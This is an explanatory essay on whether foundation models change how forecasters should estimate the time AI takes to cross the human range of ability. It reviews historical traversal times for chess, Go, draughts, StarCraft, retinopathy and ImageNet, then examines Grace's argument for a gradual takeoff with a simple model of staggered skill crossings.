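# Whether foundation models changed the reference class for AI crossing the human range

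## The question and the terms it needs

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), a program that did one thing well could do nothing else. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts or read a contract. Twenty years later the best chess programs were stronger but just as narrow. Grandmasters had helped write their rules for judging positions, and programmers had added many search tricks that made sense only in chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) noted in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that adapting such a program to another problem would take a great deal of human work.

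Developers now test a new language model on dozens of unrelated subjects and publish the scores on the day they release it. Anthropic, an AI company, released its model Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, with a test report, *System Card* (2026), that covers subjects from law and medicine to code and mathematics. A single network worked through 1,235 legal assignments of the kind a partner gives an associate, answered 525 medical conversations that physicians had written, repaired faults in real software projects, and scored 42 out of 42 on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's own model in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, show the same breadth. According to the November announcement, the newer Claude model designed three working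 electronic devices during testing and rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

*Specialised systems*, meaning AI systems built and trained for one task or a few closely related ones, typically took years or decades to go from beginner level to better than the best people at games such as chess and Go. Some writers inferred that general AI would also pass through the range of human ability slowly. Since about 2018, single networks have improved at many tasks together, and it is no longer obvious that forecasts should rely on the old cases. Those cases may still apply if AI progresses through the human range separately on each task, whatever kind of system is used. Perhaps the newer models need a record of their own, or perhaps neither record is much of a guide to a general AI that nobody has yet built.

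The answer affects how much warning people will have. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long it would take to get from AI with the ability of a normal person to AI with the ability of Einstein, and expected it to take a while. If it takes decades, people can watch AI of ordinary ability at work, find out how it fails and change their laws before anything stronger arrives. If it takes a year, the first systems worth worrying about and systems better than every expert will arrive within the same budget cycle, so people will have to do most of their preparation before they have much to observe.

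### Why "human level" is a span

A chess program that beats someone who learned the game last week may lose every game to the world champion, so "human-level chess" doesn't specify a particular strength. The *human range* on a task is the span of skill from a human beginner to the best human. The research project AI Impacts uses the idea this way in its index page *Range of human performance*, which lists studies of how long AI took to cross the range in chess, Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

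The vagueness gets worse when the subject is general ability. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that "human-level artificial intelligence" is poorly defined and may not capture what matters most for society. They proposed "transformative AI" as an alternative. A smaller fix is to name the task and the level every time.

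A *crossing* is the first time an AI system matches a stated human level on a task. Deep Blue's win in 1997 was a crossing at the level of the world champion. Claude Opus 5's 42 points are well above the 29 that earned a gold medal at the 2026 Olympiad, but the date of the crossing is when any system first reached the gold standard. The human level has to be stated because the Olympiad tests school students, though extraordinary ones, and a perfect paper does not show whether a system has reached the level of a research mathematician.

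A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the test given to the AI. Without one, a crossing cannot be dated, however high or low the AI's score is, and often none is given. On the legal assignments, for example, Claude Opus 5 met 93.7% of the graders' criteria on average but met every criterion on only 23.6% of the assignments. Anthropic gives no lawyers' score alongside these figures, so we cannot tell from them whether a junior lawyer would do better.

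The top of the range can also be hard to define, because in some fields it is marked only by the best work anyone has done, not by an examination. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped to lower it to 186. This result beats the previous human best, but on one problem and with people involved. Whether it counts as a crossing depends on how the level is stated and whether a joint effort qualifies.

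*Traversal time* is the time between crossing a low human level and crossing a high one on the same task. In chess, it was about four decades from beginners to Kasparov. It is measured in calendar time and spans different systems, since the program that beats the champion is not the one that beat beginners many years earlier. The choice of endpoints matters a good deal, because starting from a strong club player instead of a beginner gives a shorter time for the same history.

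### From single tasks to general ability

Traversal time is measured on a single task, whereas *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. Suppose AI became able to do the whole job of an average office worker, and three years later it far outdid the best specialists in every field. That takeoff would have lasted three years. There is no past takeoff to measure, so forecasters have to use other evidence, and traversal times on single tasks are an obvious candidate.

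Borrowing of this kind relies on a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. A family can estimate how long its new kitchen will take by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took. This method is often more accurate than reasoning from the builder's plan, but every case belongs to many classes. An insurer estimating the lifespan of a sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons gets one figure from sixty-year-olds, another from smokers and a third from marathon runners. The insurer cannot choose among these groups from death records alone and also needs some idea of what causes people to die.

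Chess programs and language models are both computer systems that developers improved until the systems beat people at some task. Whether they are similar enough to belong in the same reference class depends on how each kind of system improves, which depends in turn on how developers build it.

### How developers make a foundation model

A *foundation model* is one network trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers in two stages.

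The first is *pretraining*. Developers gather an enormous body of text and have the network predict parts of it, such as a hidden word from the words around it, or the next word from the beginning of a passage. A computer compares each prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely, then repeats this with the next example. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. Because the text supplies the correct answers, nobody has to label the data, which removes the cost that had kept earlier training sets small.

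The second stage is adaptation, which takes two forms. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the pretrained network further on a smaller set of examples of the desired task, which changes the weights again. In *prompting*, they leave the weights unchanged and describe the task in ordinary words, sometimes with a few worked examples. Today's assistants are adapted in both ways. For example, Anthropic pretrained Claude Opus 5 on a mixture of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, then fine-tuned it to behave as an assistant. Users then prompt that assistant.

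One training run can raise many skills because guessing missing words in different kinds of text takes different skills. In a contract, the guess may depend on which party owes the money; in a proof, it may depend on the previous line of algebra; and in a doctor's notes, it may depend on what usually causes a rash. Training on all these texts pushes a single set of weights towards whatever helps with each of them, and some of what helps with one, such as following a chain of conditions, helps with others. A larger network or a better training method then improves the abilities that all later uses share. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, called this *homogenization*. Any improvement in the shared model can immediately benefit everything built on it, and everything built on it also inherits its flaws.

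Some direct evidence supports this account. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its models had outperformed specialised protein models in a test of how well they predicted the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The company had not explicitly trained its models for this task, and the virus variants came from unpublished work, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

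But a release involves more than pretraining. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional work, so some of its gains on office tasks come from training aimed at those tasks. Gains can also be uneven. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, the score on a hard test of software repair rose by 10 percentage points, while the score on the physicians' conversations, after a correction for long-winded answers, rose by 2.4. Scores that rise with the same release may or may not share a cause, and much of the later argument depends on how far they do.

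### From GPT and BERT to the foundation model, 2018–2021

Foundation models apply older basic methods at a much larger scale. Neural networks and self-supervised learning had existed for decades, and computer vision researchers had long pretrained networks on one set of labelled images to use them on another. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the increase in scale to faster chips, far more training data and the Transformer, a 2017 network design that makes good use of chips working in parallel.

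In 2018 OpenAI published GPT, a network pretrained to predict the next word. That October a team at Google followed with BERT, which learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) added a single output layer to the same pretrained network for each task and fine-tuned it. They got the best results then known on eleven language tasks, including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Until then, teams had commonly designed a separate architecture for each such task. Within about a year, starting from BERT or something like it had become normal practice.

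Fine-tuning still required a separate round of training for each task. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), largely removed that requirement. Its developers specified each task purely in text, with a few examples, and did not update the weights. The results sometimes came close to those of the best fine-tuned systems, though the model still struggled on some datasets. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 (2019). Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 to pick up tasks from a prompt, or expected that it would.

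*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report from August 2021, introduced the term "foundation model". It rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the same approach was spreading to images and protein sequences, and "general-purpose model" because that name hid the fact that these models are unfinished until someone adapts them. It justified the new name more by the change in how people research and use AI than by any break in the underlying technique. So the name does not by itself show that these models need their own reference class. One can accept the whole report and still expect progress on each task to look much as it did before.

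### One algorithm, three trainings

Even before language models, some AI could manage several tasks without a redesign. In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and learned each game by playing against itself. Within 24 hours of starting from random moves, it reached a superhuman level in each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats it as the first demonstration that a game-playing program could be both general and strong.

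AlphaZero's generality was in its training method. Silver and colleagues used the same learning algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go, with almost identical settings, but they trained a separate instance for each game from random weights. The instance that mastered chess could not play shogi, and nothing it learned improved the shogi instance. With a foundation model, different tasks share the trained network itself. AlphaZero therefore falls somewhere between Deep Blue and GPT-3, and people who disagree about the reference class can reasonably disagree about where to place it.

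The choice of clock also matters. AlphaZero went through the entire human range of chess in less than a day of training, but this did not reduce the traversal time for chess to a day, because other programs had crossed that range long before.

### Measuring the range in computation

Besides counting years, we can measure a crossing by how much training computation grew. AI progress depends heavily on this computation, which has grown so fast that people count it in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten. Going from 1 to 100 is two OOMs. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, an increase of slightly more than two OOMs.

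Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, since they get the same result from less work. *Effective compute* combines the two: it is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. In symbols,

$$E = C \times A,$$

where $C$ is the computation actually performed and $A$ is the number of times less computation the new method needs than some older reference method. Suppose a laboratory uses ten times as much computation as before, and its new algorithm needs only a third as much for the same score. Effective compute has gone up thirtyfold, or about 1.5 OOMs.

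This gives a second way to describe the human range. If moving from the low human level to the high one takes $w$ OOMs of effective compute, and developers add $g$ OOMs a year, the traversal time in years is

$$T = \frac{w}{g}.$$

In a hypothetical example, AI takes eight years to cross a range four OOMs wide if effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, and four years if it grows by one OOM a year. The formula assumes that skill rises fairly regularly with effective compute and that effective compute grows at a steady rate, neither of which is guaranteed. But it does separate two possible explanations for why a game took decades, which historical dates alone don't distinguish. The distance from beginner to champion may be large, or few people may have been spending much on the computers that played the game.

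## The historical record of specialised systems

Most of what people cite about how quickly older AI systems crossed the human range comes from six short studies that AI Impacts published between 2018 and 2020. Each study estimates how long AI took to cross that range on one task.

| Task | Low human level | High human level | Dates | Traversal time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner, rated about 800 | Highest human rating on record, 2882 | 1957–2006 | about 49 years |
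| English draughts | Roughly a novice | World champion | about 1956–1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, 30 kyu | Top-ranked player in the world | before 1987–2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned the game | Strong professional | 1998–2018 | about 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below eye specialists | Level with eye specialists or slightly better | 1996–2016 | "about ten years", though the dates are 20 apart |
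| ImageNet | Untrained adults, 19% error | Best trained annotator, 5.1% error | 2012–2015 | 3 years |

AI took decades to cross the human range in the games, but three years on ImageNet, a test in which programs name what is in a photograph. Some of the dates behind these figures are well established, but others are little better than guesses.

### Where the dates come from

Chess has the best scale. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. Someone rated $d$ points higher can expect to score a fraction

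$$P(d) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the points, or about 76% for a gap of 200. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the clock in 1957 because a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec shows a program rated about 800 in that year. Moravec gave no source. It was probably Alex Bernstein's program, the first that could play a complete game. Another chart, also without sources, has a machine above 1000 in about 1950.

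The study uses 2006 as the end date for chess, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov, because winning one match does not show that the machine was the stronger player overall. Ending in 1997 would cut the time taken to cross the human range from 49 years to 40. Raising the bottom of the range cuts it by more. The best programs of about 1980 played at around 2000, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). That is well above the average player's 1500 and a little below professional level, and getting from there to the top took 26 years.

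AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) had no ratings to use. Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a draughts program on television in February 1956, and a later history of the game reports that the program easily beat novices. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later. The paper dates the end of the crossing to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. In the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, Chinook's makers attribute this victory to "human frailty". According to the university, Chinook was clearly much stronger than any human by 1996, so a stricter end date adds only two years.

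The StarCraft figure is shakier. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts the period in 1998, the year the game came out. The game's built-in opponent doesn't count, because it can see things that a human player cannot. Korzekwa had the impression, from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, that a fair program could beat a new player from the beginning. The period ends with the win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over the professional known as MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, which is a high professional level but not the top of the human range. That win was also in StarCraft II, a different game from the one used for the start date.

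The record for diabetic retinopathy includes no beginner level. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) compares programs with specialists on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that a reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes that a reader clears. Fourteen ophthalmologists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first program, in 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it caught more disease than the doctors but raised more false alarms. Google's program reached 97.5% and 93.4% in late 2016. The study therefore covers two decades of progress over a short stretch near the top of the human range.

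AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its low level of human performance from five staff members and friends, who tried the test with no time limit. A picture counts as correct if any of five guesses is right. The five scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81% (19% error). The high level is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images. AlexNet, a neural network, passed the low level in 2012 with 15.3% error, and another network passed the high level in 2015 with 4.5%.

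One annotator is a poor proxy for the best human. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people and spent a year on the comparison, using corrected labels that allow a picture to have several right answers. Only the latest models from 2020 matched their best labeller. On this evidence, AI took eight years to cross the human range on ImageNet, nearly three times as long as the single-annotator comparison suggests, but still much less time than in chess.

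### Go from 30 kyu to the top

Go's fine-grained ranks make it possible to see how much the answer depends on definitions. Beginners start at 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. Amateur dan grades then rise from 1 to about 7, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. When players differ in strength, the weaker one can start with extra stones on the board, called a handicap.

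Handicaps make it possible to turn ranks into distances. Nick Wedd, who keeps a record of matches between people and Go programs, did this for computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. One amateur grade counts as one stone and one professional grade as a third of a stone, with a 1-dan professional at 6⅓ amateur dan. A 9-dan professional then comes out at 9 amateur dan. If we write 1 dan as 1, 1 kyu as 0 and 30 kyu as −29, the human range is

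$$9 - (-29) = 38 \text{ stones}.$$

Grace found in a 2013 survey of algorithms that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. At that pace, crossing the whole human range would take 38 years.

Placing a program on the scale is hard because handicap games can give very different ratings for the same program. Wedd counted a handicap of $n$ stones as worth $n - \tfrac{1}{2}$. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals, whom Wedd treated as 6 dan, each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading program. Handtalk won two of the three games, which suggests a strength of about $6 - 10\tfrac{1}{2} = -4\tfrac{1}{2}$, or between 5 and 6 kyu. But Müller noted in *Computer Go Game Records* that in the same year the 1-dan professional Janice Kim gave Handtalk 25 stones and still won, though by only a few points. With Kim's strength taken as $6\tfrac{1}{3}$, the same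 arithmetic gives $6\tfrac{1}{3} - 24\tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 19 kyu.

These two estimates of the same program's strength in the same year differ by almost 14 stones, more than a third of the human range. Wedd left out handicaps of 18 stones or more, and handicap stones may not be additive when the handicap is that large. Kim may also have found weaknesses that the trainees missed. Either way, if "beginner" meant 10 kyu instead of 30, nobody could tell from these games whether programs had passed that level by 1997.

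Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, avoided the worst of this problem by using 30 kyu as beginner level. Early programs mostly stayed out of human tournaments and had no ratings, so the start date rests on informed guesses. David Fotland, who wrote a leading program, and a Go wiki both put programs above beginner level by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968, and nobody knows how well it played. Programs therefore reached beginner level sometime between 1968 and 1987, and took between 30 and 49 years to cross the human range.

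The end date is more certain. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017. Three games are weak evidence, but in October DeepMind reported a new version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a gap of about 363 points under the Elo formula. The new version was therefore stronger than Ke unless he was ahead of the May version by more than that, in which case the May version would have won at most about 11% of games against him. Grace chose 2017 as the end date. Alternatives are March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, and October 2015, when it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first win by a program against a professional without a handicap. Neither would change the end date by more than two years.

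The choice of low end can change the crossing time by decades. If the range covers only people who have studied Go seriously, it begins at about 1 dan. John Tromp, who is roughly that strong, beat the program Many Faces of Go in a challenge at the end of 2010 and lost heavily to another, Zen, in early 2012, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Programs took five to seven years to get from that level to passing the best player in the world. The figure of "over 30 years" is measured from the level of complete beginners, and programs spent most of that time at levels a keen amateur would call weak.

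### Why board games took decades

Most game programs before AlphaGo searched through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, then scored the resulting positions with rules that people had written. Each extra move ahead multiplies the number of positions. If each side has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million. A program's skill therefore rises steadily only if its computing power keeps multiplying.

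Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured this for chess, using 31 programs between 1957 and 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more Elo points. The distance from 800 to 2882 is 2082 points, so the human range in chess is about 8.6 OOMs wide. This is computing power used while playing, not in training, but the formula $T = w/g$ works the same way. Chess programs added only 0.14 OOMs a year, or 38%, which gives

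$$T = \frac{8.6}{0.14} \approx 61 \text{ years},$$

somewhat longer than the 49 in the historical dates. Had programmers somehow managed a tenfold increase every year, the same distance would have taken under nine years.

How much of the progress came from hardware is disputed. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess strength, which seems to leave only 12% for better programming. Grace estimated in 2013, from noisy data, that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress in both chess and Go. The lower estimate looks more plausible. Hardware and software both improved steadily for sixty years, so a regression on hardware alone will also pick up much of the effect of software. Thompson and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a modern chess program would have matched Kasparov on a single ordinary computer from 1994,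 whereas Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors.

Search also suits some games better than others. After one move by each side, there are up to 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but it is much harder to write rules for judging who is winning a half-finished game of Go. According to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly helped Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs kept using them to look further ahead.

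Traversal time also depends on how many people were working on the problem. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's win over Nealey gave the false impression that draughts was a solved game, and researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored draughts for more than 25 years. The Chinook project began in 1989 and held the world title five years later. The 38-year traversal time therefore overstates how hard the game was for people who were trying, but five years understates it, because hardware had improved enormously in the meantime.

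Go had a steadier following of enthusiasts. Most of the programs that Grace listed in 2013 were the work of one or two people, and the others came from university groups. By contrast, DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo.

### Slow and fast phases in Go

Monte Carlo tree search ended the stagnation in Go. A program using this method plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts how often each first move leads to a win, and spends more of its time on the moves that are doing well. It doesn't need handwritten rules for judging a half-finished game. It can also spread the work over many processors, so hardware became useful again. *The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) describes how Go defied the classical methods for decades before programs of the new type reached the level of human masters. In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya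 Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with a handicap of four stones, whereas Handtalk had needed 11 stones against trainees.

From late 2014 programmers added deep neural networks to Go programs, training them on examples to recognise promising moves. In October 2015 AlphaGo, which combined such networks with Monte Carlo search, played at a low professional level. Nineteen months later it beat Ke Jie. The October 2017 version was about 363 Elo points stronger than the May version. Go programs had gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s, according to Thompson and colleagues, so AlphaGo made about four years of ordinary progress in those five months. Games between versions of one program can exaggerate the difference in strength, but probably not by enough to make that pace normal.

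DeepMind's advance in Go came partly from new methods and partly from spending far more than anyone before it. According to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the smallest version of AlphaGo, which ran on 48 CPUs and one GPU, was at most slightly stronger than the best existing programs. The largest version ran the same algorithm on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The rating rose from about 2200 for the smallest version to well over 3000 for the largest, or from amateur to professional level. Brundage suggested that if the project had started ten or twenty years later, extra hardware might have taken it directly from amateur to superhuman. On this account, when and how quickly AI crosses the human range depends partly on when someone decides to fund the attempt.

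Progress in Go arguably shows less of a break. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one or two years early, depending on which AlphaGo match is used as the endpoint. Extrapolating the ratings would have given a good forecast even without any knowledge of neural networks. Over thirty years, the standstill and the bursts averaged out to something close to a steady trend, although the pace of improvement looked very different in 2000–2006 than in 2015–2017.

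### Why ImageNet went faster

A change of method also shortened the crossing of the human range in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* records that every team in the ImageNet contest got at least 25% of the images wrong in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, got 16.4% wrong, and a variant of the same model got 15.3% wrong. The conditions were unusually good because a very large set of labelled pictures already existed, graphics chips had become fast enough to train neural networks on them, and researchers could see from an annual contest which methods were working.

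Much of the contrast with chess comes from where the human range begins. Chess programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play. Image classifiers took at least 14 years, from an early network of 1998 to AlexNet, to match untrained adults, who have been recognising objects since infancy. Asher Ellis, whose independent project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* covers the same contest, writes that people went wrong by confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or by not knowing that a category existed. Practising on a few hundred pictures fixes much of this. The range from untrained to trained people was therefore narrow, and the programs made most of their progress before they reached the bottom of it.

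Retinopathy detection gives a reason to doubt that machines simply progress faster on perception tasks. For twenty years, programs reduced either missed cases or false alarms at the expense of the other. A 2007 program had 86% sensitivity and 77% specificity, while a 2013 program had 97% sensitivity and 59% specificity. Google's neural network later did well on both measures.

### How far six cases can be trusted

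Four of the six cases are games, because researchers can use old game results to date a crossing. Games have winners, many have ratings, and people of every skill level play them. Few jobs leave similar records, so we don't know, for example, when software overtook the worst, the average and the best bookkeepers.

It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Grace warned in 2013 that the problems people report on may be those with unusually fast or slow progress, and that easily measured things may improve faster than vague but important ones. If easily measured things do improve faster, the record makes AI look quicker than it was. The list also includes only tasks on which machines had reached the top of the human range, or nearly, by 2020. It leaves out tasks on which they were still partway through the range, which would tend to have longer times.

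But the series also leaves out quick cases. Brundage found that AI programs were roughly as good as people at Atari video games for only a very short period, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, the average score across the games was about six times the human level. If the series had included Atari, the claim that games take decades would have had an exception from the start.

The six cases in the table are also not fully independent. Chess and draughts programs used the same kind of search on the same generations of computers, and progress in draughts stalled partly because its researchers had moved to chess. The other four crossings all ended between 2015 and 2018, each with a deep neural network, and the Go and StarCraft systems came from the same company. If neural networks had started to work well ten years earlier or later, all four end dates would probably have moved together. For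 predicting how general AI will develop, the record is therefore closer to two histories than six, one of search on steadily improving hardware and one of deep learning arriving in several fields at once.

### Ellis's attempt to extend the record

Ellis tried to remedy this by adding more tasks. The project began with a suggestion from AI Impacts to take skills in which machines have surpassed people and find out how long the machines took to go from the worst human performance to average, and from average to superhuman. Ellis chose poker, image classification, summarising text, making pictures and handling physical objects.

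Poker comes closest to providing a usable measure of how long AI took to cross the human range. In limit hold 'em, a program named Loki played better than the average person in 1997, and another, Cepheus, was unbeatable 18 years later, in 2015. The two results are not quite comparable, because Loki played against several opponents and Cepheus against one. In the more popular form, with six players and no limit on bets, a program first beat professionals decisively in 2019.

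Ellis found that AI took four years to go from beginner to superhuman on ImageNet, compared with three in the AI Impacts study. The totals are similar, but the two studies define the levels differently. AI Impacts sets the top of the human range at the performance of an annotator with 5.1% error, while Ellis treats that annotator as average and sets the superhuman level at half that error. Researchers have also found that about 6% of the dataset's labels are wrong, so small differences near the top may reflect labelling mistakes.

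The comparisons for the remaining tasks are less reliable. In summarising, the "beginner" system of 2005 picked out sentences from a document, while the "average" system of 2019 wrote new ones, so the 14 years between them span two different tasks. In art, Ellis recorded seven years from above average to superhuman, but also wrote that AI and human performance were hard to compare because people still had to guide the programs.

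Ellis stopped treating timing as the main aim, mostly for practical reasons. Developers often test programs only against experts, so nobody knows when the programs passed a beginner or an average person. In other tasks, machines and people differ in kind, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. The project turned to what machines and people each do well, what errors they make, and whether AI would replace people at the task or assist them. For physical dexterity, the timeline lists a first attempt, a 1972 Japanese humanoid robot that took about 45 seconds per step, but no date for reaching even beginner level.

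## The argument from specialised systems to general AI

Grace's 2015 post, which asked how long AI would need to get from ordinary ability to Einstein's, replied to a picture popularised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. On Yudkowsky's line of intelligence, the village idiot and Einstein are very close together, and the mouse is far below both. An AI that climbs this line steadily would spend years below the village idiot, then pass Einstein very soon after reaching the village idiot's level. Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that, for all we know, AI could match an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein the next day.

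The best argument for this picture is that human brains are nearly identical to one another compared with the brains of other animals. Grace's post drew on a companion page, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, which lists evidence that people nevertheless differ a lot in what they can do. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

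But this doesn't show that engineers will find the human range wide. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would vary whether or not intelligence is hard to improve. As AI Impacts puts it, "You can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece", but knowing this is little help in making the machine better. Since neither the similarity of brains nor the variety of people settles the question, Grace looked at what had happened with machines.

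Her argument has three premises:

1. Specialised systems usually cross the human range slowly.
2. If you combine many narrow skills, each moving gradually through the human range at a different time, overall performance won't change much more rapidly than the separate skills do.
3. It isn't clear that a more general method should progress faster than a specialised one.

She concluded that general AI will probably take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to at least that of an AI researcher, but she did not say how many years.

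For the first premise, Grace cited chess and Go programs, which took decades to cross the human range, and backgammon programs, which took about two decades. In 2015, machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill. The clearest cases where AI crossed the range quickly were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic, simple board games and narrow perceptual tasks.

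### The exceptions Grace allowed

Grace named several ways the argument could fail. Chess, Go, poker and backgammon programs use different algorithms, but the games are similar enough that all of them could be exceptions. Progress in chess and Go may also have come mostly from hardware, while progress in general AI may come from better algorithms or more training data, which might not improve at the same pace as hardware.

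Her most interesting exception is that human thinking may scale better than chess programs do. She estimated that a chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware. For people, she made a rough calculation from brain size. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of roughly 1/3 with intelligence, so a doubling corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence, worth perhaps 300 Elo points.

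The calculation is shaky, as Grace said. It extrapolates from a correlation among people with similar brains to a brain twice the size, and the Elo figure relies on an estimate that she called unjustified. But at 300 points per doubling, the 2082 points between a chess beginner and the highest human rating would take about seven doublings. Chess programs doubled their computing power about every 2.15 years, so they would have crossed that range in 15 years, rather than the 61 years implied by their actual rate of improvement.

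A reader commenting on Grace's post raised a different doubt. A chess champion differs from a beginner in years of practice as well as talent. If practice accounts for most of the gap, the decades that programs took to cross it don't show that the range of general intelligence is wide. The commenter compared practice to fine-tuning and asked how quickly AI would cross the human range if only the quality of pretraining changed. AI Impacts similarly conceded that general intelligence might behave differently because training has smaller effects on it.

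### What happens when skills cross at different times

Foundation models test the second premise. Separate teams built the chess, translation and driving systems on separate schedules, so nobody would expect them to cross the human range at the same time. When one training run improves many skills, the crossings may coincide. A small model can show how much depends on whether they do.

Score each skill from 0, where AI is at the bottom of the human range, to 1, where it is at the top. Suppose that skill $i$ follows an S-shaped curve,

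$$p_i(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{t - m_i}{w}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $m_i$ is the date on which the skill is halfway up, and $w$ is the width of the curve as a standard deviation. Here $w$ is in years, not in OOMs as in the earlier formula for traversal time. A skill takes about $2.56w$ years to go from 10% to 90% of the range.

Now let the midpoints $m_i$ follow a bell curve around an average date $M$, with standard deviation $s$. The average over all skills is another S-shaped curve:

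$$P(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{t - M}{\sqrt{w^2 + s^2}}\right).$$

This is because $p_i(t)$ can be read as the chance that a random date, drawn from a bell curve of width $w$ around $m_i$, falls before $t$. Averaging over skills is then the same as drawing a midpoint at random and adding an independent random offset. Variances of independent draws add, so the total variance is $w^2 + s^2$.

The three cases below use invented numbers for illustration. All figures are in years, and those in the last two columns are measured from the date when the average skill is halfway up.

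| Invented case | $w$ | $s$ | Width of the average | Average goes from 10% to 90% in | Last of 100 skills typically reaches 90% after | The same, if one skill's midpoint is 30 years late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow and staggered | 8 | 10 | 12.8 | 33 | 35 | 40 |
| Fast and staggered | 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 26 | 26 | 31 |
| Fast and together | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 31 |

Grace describes the slow and staggered case. Making every skill cross eight times as fast only shortens the overall rise from 33 years to 26, because most of its length comes from skills crossing at different times. So her first premise could be badly wrong and her conclusion would still largely hold. Slow skills that all cross together ($w = 8$, $s = 0.5$) also produce a gradual rise, which has a width of 8.0 and takes 21 years. Overall ability rises abruptly only if $w$ and $s$ are both small.

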